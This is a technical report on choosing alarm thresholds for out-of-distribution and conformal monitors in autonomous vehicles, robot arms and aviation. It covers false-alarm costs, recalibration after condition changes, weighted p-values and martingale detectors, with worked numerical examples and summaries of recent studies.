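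One false alarm can be enough to delay a response. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) gave 80 drivers in a motorway simulator three alerts each of an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, one of them false. Drivers whose first alert was true held up the emergency vehicle by 1.6 seconds on average. Drivers who had already received a false alert held it up by 8.5 seconds at their first true one. By the last alert, which was true for everyone, the delays were 3.6 and 4.0 seconds, and the order of the alerts no longer made a significant difference. Early false alarms may therefore delay responses more than later ones, though the study tested only one false alarm per driver.

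In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) tested larger numbers of false alarms. In their first experiment, 46 drivers watched short dashcam videos that all contained a hazard and reported which side it was on. In one block of videos, warning beeps accompanied 80% of the hazards. Drivers responded about 400 milliseconds faster when the beep came half a second before the hazard, and the beep still helped when it came slightly late.

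In the second experiment, 48 new drivers watched videos of which only half contained a hazard. The presence or absence of a beep matched that of a hazard in 80% of the videos for one group and 50% for the other. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately than without beeps. In the 80% group, four of every five beeps were correct, a much higher share than a typical OOD monitor would reach when degradation is rare.

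The two experiments are hard to compare directly because the second also made hazards less common. The drivers were right about 93% of the time, which left little room for improvement, and they were watching videos with full attention. Song and Wolfe also cite simulator studies in which warnings helped despite false-alarm rates above 20%. They suggest that the number of false alarms may explain why their results differ, since several earlier studies included eight or fewer per session and theirs included at least 20.

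Evidence from real alarm systems points in the same direction. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared 15 care providers who used default alarm thresholds on medical devices with 15 who used thresholds adjusted to the patient's condition. The second group had fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them. Across all 30 people, the correlation between alarm workload and response rate was −0.54. In aviation, pilots sometimes switch off the sound of terrain warnings that bother them on low flights. AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts* reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned them that this can lead to a crash into terrain, particularly in worsening weather.

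Engineers can account for ignored alarms in the cost formula by replacing D(ε) with ρD(ε), where ρ is the share of correct alarms that people act on. For the monitor with a shift of two, setting ε = 0.16 detects 84% of degraded inputs, but only 5% of the alarms are correct. If operators come to ignore half of the correct alarms, the effective detection rate falls to 42%. At ε = 0.016, with operators who act on every alarm, the rate is 44%, with a tenth as many false alarms. The value ρ = 0.5 is an assumption, and none of these studies measured ρ for an OOD monitor. A team can measure it in a simulator that reproduces the alarm rate and the share of false alarms that operators would meet in use.

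### How the response changes the costs

A false alarm that adds a line to a log file does almost no harm, while one that stops a car on a motorway can cause a collision. The response also determines how much harm a correct alarm prevents.

| Response | Cost when the input is normal | Harm prevented when the input is degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Storage and time to review the records | None at the time |
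| Slowing down | A longer journey | Part of it, because the vehicle needs less distance to stop |
| Switching sensor | Worse performance if the backup is less precise | Most of it, if the degradation doesn't affect the backup |
| Handing over to a person | An interruption and some loss of trust | Depends on whether the person has time to take over |
| Emergency stop | Delay and the risk of a rear-end collision | Most of it for a ground vehicle, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop |

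Some systems respond to an alarm by changing how they plan. In *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024) simulated a car that normally relies on neural networks to predict a pedestrian's path. When a conformal OOD monitor raises an alarm, the car avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at an assumed top speed. After a false alarm the car can still make progress, though more cautiously, whereas a false alarm ended the task for the simulated taxiing aircraft of Sinha and colleagues.

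### A warning threshold and an action threshold

A system with more than one response can use a high ε for the mild response and a low ε for the drastic one. Engineers set each threshold by comparing its response with the next milder one, not with doing nothing.

Suppose an unhandled degraded input costs 100 units. Slowing down costs 1 unit and prevents half the harm, while stopping costs 20 units and prevents all of it. If the car can only slow down, the benefit of catching a degraded input is 50 times the cost of a false alarm, and the best ε is 0.09 at μ = 2 and π = 1%. If the car already slows at this threshold, an unnecessary stop adds 19 units of cost and a necessary one prevents 50 more units of harm. This lower ratio of benefit to cost gives a threshold of about 0.0024 for stopping.

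| Policy | Unnecessary responses per 10,000 inputs | Total cost per 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 10,000 |
| Stop at p ≤ 0.0063 | 63 stops | 8,140 |
| Slow at p ≤ 0.09 | 890 slowdowns | 7,170 |
| Slow at p ≤ 0.09, stop at p ≤ 0.0024 | 866 slowdowns and 24 stops | 6,590 |

The combined policy has the lowest cost and causes fewer than half as many unnecessary stops as the stop-only policy. It needs more than 400 calibration inputs for p-values to get as low as 0.0024. The calculation treats inputs as unrelated. For video, whose frames are related, engineers can instead set two levels on a running statistic such as CUSUM, so that the car slows at the lower level and stops at the higher one.

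Aircraft cockpits already use graded alerts. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), a guide for aircraft makers, separates alerts into warnings, cautions and advisories. Warnings require an immediate response, cautions require immediate awareness and a later response, and advisories may require no response. Warnings are red, and cautions are amber or yellow. Some cautions cover conditions that can develop into a time-critical warning, such as flying too close to the ground. The FAA recommends presenting the caution and the warning consistently so that the crew can connect them.

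### Uncertain base rates and costs

Engineers rarely know π well. They can estimate it by inspecting randomly chosen frames, but if 10 of 1,000 independent frames are degraded, the 95% confidence interval for π runs from 0.5% to 1.8%. π also changes with season and place, so an estimate from summer driving is a poor guide to its value in November fog.

The monitor's own alarm rate is a poor guide when degradation is rare. If a is the share of all inputs that raise an alarm, then

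$$\pi = \frac{a - \varepsilon}{D(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon}.$$

With ε = 0.05 and a detection rate of 64%, an alarm rate of 5.6% implies that 1% of inputs are degraded. But a monitor with 999 calibration inputs can have a true false-alarm rate of 5.6% because of an unlucky calibration set, and it would produce the same alarm rate with no degraded inputs.

The costs are even harder to estimate. Most missed frames do no harm, but a few may contribute to a fatal crash, so the average cost of a miss depends on rare events that may never occur in testing. The cost of a false alarm also grows if repeated false alarms make people lose trust in the monitor.

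Engineers can test how much these uncertainties matter by calculating the cost of each candidate threshold under several assumptions. The next table, again using μ = 2 and π = 1%, shows how far each threshold's expected cost exceeds the lowest possible for that row.

| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | ε = 0.016 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 20% | 143% |
| 30 | 16% | 0% | 30% |
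| 100 | 82% | 30% | 0% |

A team that believes the cost ratio is between 10 and 100 can choose ε = 0.05, which keeps the expected cost within about 30% of the minimum at all three ratios. The same rows also describe uncertainty about π, since at a fixed cost ratio of 30 they correspond to degraded shares of roughly 0.3%, 1% and 3%. The table would change with a different score or with milder or more severe corruption, so the test should also vary the degraded data.

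At a ratio of 10, a threshold of 0.16 costs 74% more than having no monitor. Every such test should therefore include a comparison with no monitor, even when the detection rate looks good.

### RESCUE: testing whether an alarm is worth acting on

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for simulated robot arms that follow written instructions. The monitors check the robot's behaviour or the internal values of its control network for signs of failure, and don't use conformal p-values from images. Setting their thresholds still involves the same trade-off between misses and unnecessary interventions.

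A simulator can show what would have happened after a different decision. *RESCUE* saves the complete state of the simulator and the control network every eight or ten steps of a run, then restores each saved state and tries two actions several times, with small random disturbances. One action lets the robot continue. The other is a fixed recovery script in which the robot pauses, sometimes lowers its arm and opens its gripper, then retracts the arm before continuing. A state counts as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success is at least 50%. The last recoverable state of a run is its recoverability horizon.

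The full study covered 1,562 runs, 262 of them failures, and 128,340 of these restarts. The main tests ran two control networks, OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$ (a product name, unrelated to the share π), on 481 variants of simulated tabletop tasks each. Of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failures, only 14 had a state from which continuing was likely to succeed, compared with 33 for the recovery script. The script did worse than continuing when noise was added to the same network's movements to weaken it. Of the 87 failures in that test, 41 had a state from which the script was likely to succeed, compared with 51 for continuing.

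For every monitor, more than half of the alarms came after the horizon, too late for continuing to be likely to succeed. Among the 14 failures that continuing could have rescued, the median horizon was step 44 of 220. On failed runs, the monitor that detects when the arm has stopped making progress raised its alarm at step 133 on average. But late alarms don't prove that a monitor is bad, because alarms at random times also came after the horizon in about 73% of recoverable failures.

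To compare costs, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assumed that every alarm stops the robot and starts a new attempt. A reset costs 1 unit, and the time for a typical successful run costs 0.1. They then calculated the false-alarm rate at which the monitor costs as much as never intervening:

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{d \times \text{time cost saved per detected failure}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}},$$

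where p is the share of runs that fail and d is the share of failures that raise an alarm.

For the progress monitor on OpenVLA-OFT, p was 13.7% and d was 87.9%. Stopping a failed run at step 133 instead of step 220 saved 0.09 units. A false alarm cost 1.24 units, which is the reset plus an average of 0.30 to complete the task afterwards, minus the 0.06 saved by not finishing the interrupted run. The break-even rate is therefore 1.0%, and one false alarm cancels the savings from about 14 detected failures.

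| False-alarm rate | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Target when setting the threshold | 5% | 5% |
| Measured on new runs | 7.25% | 7.04% |
| Break-even for this monitor | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Break-even for a perfect, immediate detector | 2.8–3.3% | 2.0–2.4% |

The measured rates were above the target, but even a monitor that met the target exactly would have added more cost than it saved. On OpenVLA-OFT, the progress monitor added 0.08 units to an average cost of 0.30 per completed task. A rule that used no sensors and stopped every run still going at step 168 added only 0.004. Another monitor, which uses the network's internal values, had an average false-alarm rate of 26.5% against the same 5% target. Its test runs came from new tasks, so they were not exchangeable with the runs used to set its threshold.

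Changing the response helped more than changing the threshold. When alarms triggered the recovery script instead of a reset, the extra cost was between a third and a thirteenth as large, though no monitor clearly did better than never intervening. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose the thresholds to minimize cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on new runs.

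Usual measures of quality, such as AUROC, did not reveal the problem. The monitors did well in 61 of 75 comparisons on five measures of detection and timing, but they had a lower cost than never intervening in none of 15 comparisons. They scored well partly because every failed run lasted the full 220 steps, which made failures easy to recognize from their length. When the test used only the early part of each run, the progress monitor's AUROC fell from 98% to 64%.

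These results apply to failures that only waste time. None of the 262 failures damaged anything, so a missed failure wasted less time than a false alarm. A designer would assume the opposite for a car. If each failure on OpenVLA-OFT also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and the alarms came early enough to prevent it, the formula would give the progress monitor a break-even rate of about 11% instead of 1%. Its measured rate of 7.25% would then be low enough to justify using it. Monitors also did better where failures were common. In the tests with weakened networks, using the monitor that reads internal values wasted less time than never intervening in three of six evaluations, with the largest gain where 34% of runs failed.

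### What aviation guidance requires

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its expectations for such monitors in a concept paper on machine learning that assists or works with people. Systems should check that their inputs stay within the conditions for which the designer has established performance, including both the range of each parameter and the distribution of the inputs. An OOD monitor can do this, but the paper has separate objectives for checking the model's outputs and its confidence, so an input monitor alone would not satisfy it.

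EASA also says that users should have training and procedures for handling the monitor's outputs, and should learn of unsafe conditions in time to act. The system should record monitoring results in enough detail to show when a deviation happened, how severe it was and whether deviations are becoming more common. These records can also help engineers estimate how often degradation occurs.

These objectives set no numerical limit on false alarms or misses, which leaves the choice of ε to the applicant and its safety assessment. The concept paper is also not binding. In November 2025, EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first proposed AI rules for aviation, as AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act.

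The US regulation for large aeroplanes, in the version published by the FAA (2022), covers alerts to pilots whatever technology produces them. It requires designers to minimize the effects of false and nuisance alerts and to prevent alerts that are inappropriate or unnecessary. In *Flightcrew Alerting*, the FAA adds that a condition should not produce an alert if the crew doesn't need to know about it. By that standard, an unusual image that perception handles correctly should be logged rather than shown on the cockpit display.

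The FAA guide also tells manufacturers to consider whether a single fault could disable both a function and the alert meant to report its failure. An OOD monitor that uses the same camera as the perception network can have this weakness, for example if the camera freezes on a clear image of an empty runway.

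## When normal operating conditions change after calibration

A monitor calibrated on daytime images may later run at dusk, in a new town or with a replacement camera. Although the perception model may still work well in all these conditions, the new images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration images, so ε no longer limits the false-alarm rate. If the change raises the scores of acceptable images, their p-values fall and false alarms become more frequent.

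In the shifted-normal model, suppose dusk raises the scores by half a standard deviation without harming perception. At ε = 0.05 the alarm line is 1.645, so the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 1 − Φ(1.645 − 0.5), or about 13%. The relative increase is larger for smaller ε.

| Threshold ε | False-alarm rate at dusk | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12.6% | 2.5 times |
| 0.01 | 3.4% | 3.4 times |
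| 0.001 | 0.48% | 4.8 times |

Combining frames makes the problem worse, because a harmless change adds evidence in frame after frame, just as fog does. At dusk, for example, the value of a CUSUM monitor with κ = 0.5 would grow by about 7% per frame. If the monitor were set to average at least 100 hours between false alarms at 20 frames a second, and the frames were independent, it would raise an alarm after about 11 seconds.

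Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, measured this effect on simulated scores. Partway through each run, they changed the scores without changing which outputs counted as errors. An ordinary martingale raised an alarm in 14% of runs when the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions was 0.095, and in 96% when it was 0.225. The largest gap in the dusk example is 0.197.

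According to *ConformalGuard* (2026), a method for limiting false alarms when language models screen emails, the false-alarm rate is at most ε plus the total variation distance between the old and new normal data, however normal conditions change. This distance, which engineers rarely know in practice, is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions. For the dusk scores it is also 0.197, so the limit is about 25%, twice the actual rate.

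A harmless change can also lower the scores. Suppose a better camera lowers them by 0.5. The false-alarm rate drops to 1.6%, but fog that adds 2 to a score now triggers an alarm on 44% of images instead of 64%. Nobody is likely to complain about fewer false alarms, so the loss of detection can go unnoticed.

Calibration data often covers a narrow range of conditions. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, built a monitor for a robot that reads industrial gauges. All their videos came from one office and one industrial site between 9 July and 8 August 2025, and they warn that its detection rates could differ from expectations if the surroundings or hardware later change. In *RESCUE*, a monitor with a target false-alarm rate of 5% had an actual rate of 26.5% on new tasks.

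### Separate calibration sets for known conditions

Adding dusk images to the calibration set only partly solves the problem. If the set is 80% daytime and 20% dusk, a threshold of 0.05 gives a false-alarm rate of 3.8% by day and 10% at dusk. The overall rate is 5% only while driving keeps the same mix of day and dusk. In winter, with half the driving at dusk, the overall rate would be 6.9%.

Engineers can instead keep a separate calibration set for each condition, which limits false alarms to 5% in both but takes more data. A certified limit of 1% requires at least 299 independent images per condition, so five conditions need at least 1,495.

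The monitor also needs a way to select the right calibration set. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) points out that the mix of conditions is usually unknown in use, and that there may be too little new data to estimate it. A clock and the vehicle's position can identify dusk without the image. Choosing the set by image brightness is riskier, because heavy fog could darken an image enough for the monitor to select the dusk set, which could raise the image's p-value.

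Another option is to compute a p-value against every calibration set and raise an alarm only if all of them are at or below ε. For a normal image from any listed condition, one of the p-values is valid, so the false-alarm probability is at most ε even if the monitor cannot identify the condition. The inspection robot uses a similar rule. It has one model trained on successful readings and one on known failures, each with its own calibration videos, and it flags a video as anomalous only if the video is unusual under both models.

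This rule reduces detection because a daytime image now has to cross the dusk alarm line, 2.145. The detection rate for daytime fog with a shift of 2 falls from 64% to 44%. Neither approach helps with a condition that is missing from the calibration data.

### Recalibration on recent data

Unforeseen conditions require new calibration data. Ward and colleagues call for adaptive calibration or refitting when robots work for long periods. But recalibration can cause the monitor to treat slow degradation as normal.

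Suppose dirt on a lens raises the scores by 0.1 standard deviations a week, and engineers recalibrate every week on the previous week's images. New images then score on average only 0.1 standard deviations above the calibration images, so at ε = 0.05 the monitor flags 6.1% of them every week. After 20 weeks, the scores have risen by 2 standard deviations. A monitor using the original calibration set would now flag 64% of images, but the recalibrated monitor still flags only 6.1%.

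Recalibrating only on images that raised no alarm causes a different error, because it excludes the highest-scoring 5% of normal images. Even if conditions never change, the false-alarm rate rises to 9.8% after one recalibration and 26% after five.

Engineers therefore have to choose images whether or not the monitor flagged them, and verify that they are normal. Verification can introduce its own bias. *ConformalGuard* gives the example of emails confirmed as legitimate by automatic checks, analysts or customers, where none of these methods yields a random sample. In a vehicle, images on which the camera and radar agree may include too few difficult but acceptable scenes.

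Frequent recalibration also creates more chances to draw an unlucky calibration set. Dubey and Huo calculate that if each of 100 independent certificates has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 99.4%. Dividing the 5% among the 100 certificates, so that each has a 0.05% chance of being wrong, reduces this to 4.9%. Each recalibration then needs at least 757 images, instead of 299, to certify a 1% false-alarm rate.

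### Weighted p-values

Weighted p-values keep the old calibration set but give more influence to images that resemble current conditions. The weight w(x) is a density ratio, meaning how many times as common an input like x is now as it was during calibration. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, give the formula

$$p = \frac{w_{\text{new}} + \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge s_{\text{new}}} w_i}{w_{\text{new}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i},$$

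where $s_i$ and $w_i$ are the score and weight of calibration image i. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

Suppose the calibration set has 900 daytime images and 100 dusk images, and half of current driving is at dusk. Daytime images get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and dusk images get 0.5/0.1, or 5. A new dusk image scores 1.78, and 34 daytime and 10 dusk calibration images score at least as high. Its ordinary p-value of 45/1,001, or 0.045, raises an alarm at ε = 0.05, but its weighted p-value of 0.074 does not.

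The true weights are seldom known. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) notes that engineers have to learn them from samples of old and new inputs. Hennhöfer and Preisach train a classifier to tell the two apart and use

$$\hat w(x) = \frac{\hat P(\text{new} \mid x)}{\hat P(\text{old} \mid x)} \times \frac{\text{number of old inputs}}{\text{number of new inputs}}.$$

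The false-alarm guarantee is exact only if the weights are right. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) notes that weighted methods usually assume the correction is right, and proposes testing it on incoming data before using it.

Even correct weights can make p-values too coarse. In the dusk example, the smallest possible p-value for a dusk image is 5/1,005, or about 0.005, so a threshold of 0.001 could never trigger an alarm for one. The effective sample size is

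$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2},$$

which is 360 here rather than 1,000. Hennhöfer and Preisach saw the consequences on nine small and medium-sized data sets. On one with 178 calibration examples, the ordinary method detected 28% of anomalies on average and the weighted one detected none. Their tests controlled the share of false alarms among all alarms, which can demand lower p-values than a fixed threshold does. Smoothing the weighted scores into a continuous curve raised detection to 35%, but gave up the exact guarantee for finite samples.

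Weighting also requires the old and new conditions to overlap. Hennhöfer and colleagues explain that reweighting cannot correct for regions without calibration data. If a new camera leaves a distinctive noise pattern on every image, a classifier can separate old images from new ones perfectly, and no weighting of the old images can make them represent the new ones.

Weighting can also hide degradation from an OOD monitor, as careless recalibration does, because the classifier learns which inputs have become more common, regardless of whether the change is harmless. If fog has persisted for a week, calibration images that look slightly foggy may receive large weights, which raises the weighted p-values of new foggy images.

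### WATCH: a weighted martingale

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that adapts to mild changes and raises an alarm when adaptation fails. It uses two martingales, one of which tests only whether the inputs have changed. When that martingale passes a set level, the monitor starts estimating density ratios and stops adding new inputs to the calibration set. From then on, the main martingale uses weighted p-values.

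If the weights are correct and the other assumptions hold, the probability that the main martingale ever raises a false alarm has the same upper limit as for an ordinary martingale. Comparing the two martingales also helps to find the cause of an alarm. If both have risen, the inputs have probably changed too much for the weights to correct. If only the main one has risen, the relationship between inputs and right answers has probably changed.

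The main scores measure the model's errors, so they need true labels. For numerical predictions, the score is the absolute error. For images, it is one minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. An OOD monitor in a car doesn't have the true labels when a frame arrives, although a second sensor might supply them later.

In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of patients after 500 observations towards younger, better-educated people. The model's prediction intervals still contained the right answer at least 90% of the time, as intended, so an alarm was unnecessary. The ordinary martingale raised one, but the weighted martingale did not. When the relationship between inputs and answers changed instead, the two martingales detected the change about equally fast. On three data sets, they took an average of 115 to 192 observations to detect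 it, compared with 475 to 813 for a method that tracks how often the intervals miss the right answer.

Another test brightened photographs from CIFAR-10 at increasing levels while reducing the share of clean ones. With no brightened photographs, neither martingale raised an alarm. At level 1, with more than half the photographs clean, the ordinary martingale quickly raised an alarm but the weighted one raised none. At level 3, with 40% clean, the weighted martingale rose without raising an alarm. At level 5, with 30% clean, it raised one. Because the brightness level and the share of brightened photographs increased together, the test cannot separate their effects.

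Prinster and colleagues also compared the martingales across all corruption types. MNIST-C, in the table, is a set of corrupted handwritten digits. The figures are averages over ten repetitions, and delay is counted in observations.

| Measure | Martingale | MNIST-C | CIFAR-10, level 1 | CIFAR-10, level 3 | CIFAR-10, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Weighted | 156.4 | 188.0 | 163.6 | 129.7 |
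| | Ordinary | 285.3 | 176.5 | 175.2 | 170.3 |
| Unnecessary alarms | Weighted | 7.3 | 12.2 | – | – |
| | Ordinary | 25.4 | 34.3 | – | – |
| Missed alarms | Weighted | 2.9 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| | Ordinary | 2.4 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 1.2 |

The weighted martingale raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the ordinary martingale. It missed slightly more changes on MNIST-C and at level 1, and slightly fewer at levels 3 and 5. Its shorter delays at higher levels may not come from the weights alone, because it stops adding images to its comparison set once it begins to adapt, while the ordinary martingale keeps adding corrupted images.

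The results also depend on how well the monitor estimates the density ratios. For one synthetic change in the inputs, a neural network's estimates were accurate enough to avoid an alarm. When the ratios were instead estimated with logistic regression, which can only separate old from new inputs with a straight boundary, the estimates were not accurate enough and the martingale raised an alarm on the same data.

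### The corrected theorem

The first four versions of *WATCH* included an incorrect theorem, which stated that weighted p-values are independent and uniform whenever the weights are right. This property would make the martingale's bets fair. The fifth version gives a counterexample with three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin flips. The third is 1 if the first two are 0 then 1, 0 if they are 1 then 0, and another fair coin flip if they match. Each p-value is uniform, but when the second is below 1/2, the third is below 1/3 with probability 11/24 instead of 1/3. A gambler who bets on this gains 8.3% on average, although nothing has gone wrong with the data.

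The corrected theorem adds a condition called bag sufficiency, which means that each new observation may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. Independent observations meet it, so Prinster and colleagues consider their experiments unaffected. Video generally does not, because each frame resembles the one just before it more than earlier ones.

The practical version also keeps the calibration set fixed once adaptation begins, so the theorem directly covers only the first p-value after that point. Prinster and colleagues suggest either drawing a new calibration set for every observation or assuming that the fixed set is large enough to represent the true distribution.

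### Whether silence at level 3 was right

The monitor's failure to raise an alarm at corruption level 3 was correct if the classifier was still accurate enough, but Prinster and colleagues give no accuracy figure for that level. In their appendix, they class corruptions above level 1 as harmful, and by that standard the monitor should have raised an alarm.

The weighted martingale cannot settle the question because it compares each error with the errors expected on similar inputs. If bright photographs are harder to classify, giving them more weight makes large errors look normal, so accuracy can fall without an alarm. Prinster and colleagues also mixed corrupted test images into the validation data to improve the weights, so the monitor's reference could already include errors on bright photographs.

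A designer would have to set a required accuracy and measure whether the classifier meets it. Suppose the classifier is right on 94% of clean photographs and the requirement is 90% overall. If 40% of the photographs are clean and the rest are brightened, the monitor should stay silent only if the classifier is also right on at least about 87% of the brightened ones. If the clean photographs then stopped arriving, accuracy could fall to 87%, below the requirement, even though the brightening was no more severe.

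### Thresholds that keep adjusting

Online conformal methods adjust their threshold after each result instead of fixing it at calibration. An OOD monitor could do the same by lowering ε after every alarm and raising it slightly after every silent frame, which would keep the alarm rate near 5%. But the rate would stay near 5% even after conditions got worse, so people couldn't use it to detect the change. In the shifted-normal model, steady fog with μ = 2 would raise the alarm line from 1.645 to 3.645, and the monitor would flag only 5% of foggy images instead of 64%.

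Dubey and Huo show this with a language model that answers multiple-choice questions. For each question, the system returns a set of possible answers, and a miss is a set without the correct answer. They compared a threshold that adjusts to keep the miss rate at 10% against a fixed threshold and an alarm for excess misses. Partway through each run, the questions switched to a single subject.

| Questions after the switch | Miss rate, adjusting threshold | Miss rate, fixed threshold | Alarm |
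|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10.1% | 12.6% | No |
| Business | 9.7% | 6.7% | No |
| Computer science | 10.2% | 23.6% | Yes |
| Philosophy | 10.7% | 48.6% | Yes |

On philosophy questions, the fixed threshold's miss rate nearly quadrupled, while the adjusting threshold's rate hardly changed. The adjusting threshold's answer sets also stayed about the same size, averaging 8.84 of the ten options without a change and 8.89 on philosophy. The fixed threshold's sets shrank from 8.63 options to 5.65. Because the change is hard to see in either measure when the threshold adjusts, engineers who use an adjusting threshold should record the threshold itself and run a separate alarm.

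The alarm in this experiment is a martingale that bets on misses. Each question multiplies its value by 1 + λ(M − b), where M is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, b is the highest acceptable miss rate and λ is the size of the bet. The value grows when misses are too frequent, even if the scores look normal, and is unaffected by score changes that cause no extra misses. Across all subjects, it raised an alarm in all 210 runs with a harmful change and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change. But calculating it requires the correct answer to each question it bets on. In a vehicle, the equivalent input would be a measured perception error rather than a p-value from the image.

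### Checking a monitor after deployment

A routine audit starts with randomly chosen images that a person or an independent sensor has verified as normal. The share of these images that raised an alarm estimates the current false-alarm rate. With 100 independent images and ε = 0.05, the chance of ten or more alarms is only about 3% if the true rate is still 5%. If the true rate has risen to 13%, as in the dusk example, the chance is about 82%. Engineers should run the audit separately for each main condition, since a higher rate during a few hours of dusk may barely change the monthly average.

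This audit reveals false alarms but not a reduced ability to detect degraded inputs. The better camera that lowered the false-alarm rate to 1.6% would pass easily, even though the monitor had become worse at detecting fog. Engineers therefore need to repeat the severity sweep with images from the new system after any change to the camera, lens, image processing or perception network.

Changing the scoring function also makes the old calibration scores useless, because the new scores may be on a different scale. *ConformalGuard* recommends freezing the new function, collecting fresh normal data, scoring it and recomputing the ranks before deployment. In one test by Dubey and Huo, replacing a language model with a weaker one while keeping a threshold calibrated on the old model's scores raised the miss rate from 8.9% to 15.4%. Recalibrating for the new model kept the miss rate at 8.9%.

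The fresh data must also be collected after the scoring function is chosen. In a simulation with 20 equally good candidates and a 10% limit on misses, choosing the one with the lowest threshold and reusing its calibration data gave an average miss rate of 14.2%. Drawing new data after the choice lowered the average to 10%.

Engineers should also keep the original calibration set as a fixed reference, even if the monitor uses a newer one for alarms. With the dirty lens, the alarm rate after 20 weeks is 6.1% using the newer set and 64% using the original. Such a gap is a reason to inspect the camera, but not to stop the car immediately, because a change of season could also cause it. The reference should include the images so that engineers can rescore them with a new scoring function. Before replacing a camera, engineers can record the same scenes with both cameras to measure how much the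 replacement alone changes the scores.

A fixed reference also keeps degraded images out of a martingale's comparison set, but chance errors in the reference affect every later p-value. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) examines a martingale that subtracts a penalty for this error. The martingale's median detection delay grew about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 normal observations.

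*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) avoids the need for such a penalty by using the exact probability of each new rank given the earlier ones. If m independent normal inputs have arrived and K of them raised an alarm, the probability that the next normal input raises one is

$$\frac{l + K}{n + 1 + m},$$

where l is the whole part of ε(n + 1) and the scores have no ties. With 99 calibration images, ε = 0.05 and 12 alarms among the first 100 normal images, this gives 17/200, or 8.5%. The martingale can then bet against 8.5% instead of 5%, so it doesn't mistake an unlucky calibration set for a change in conditions.
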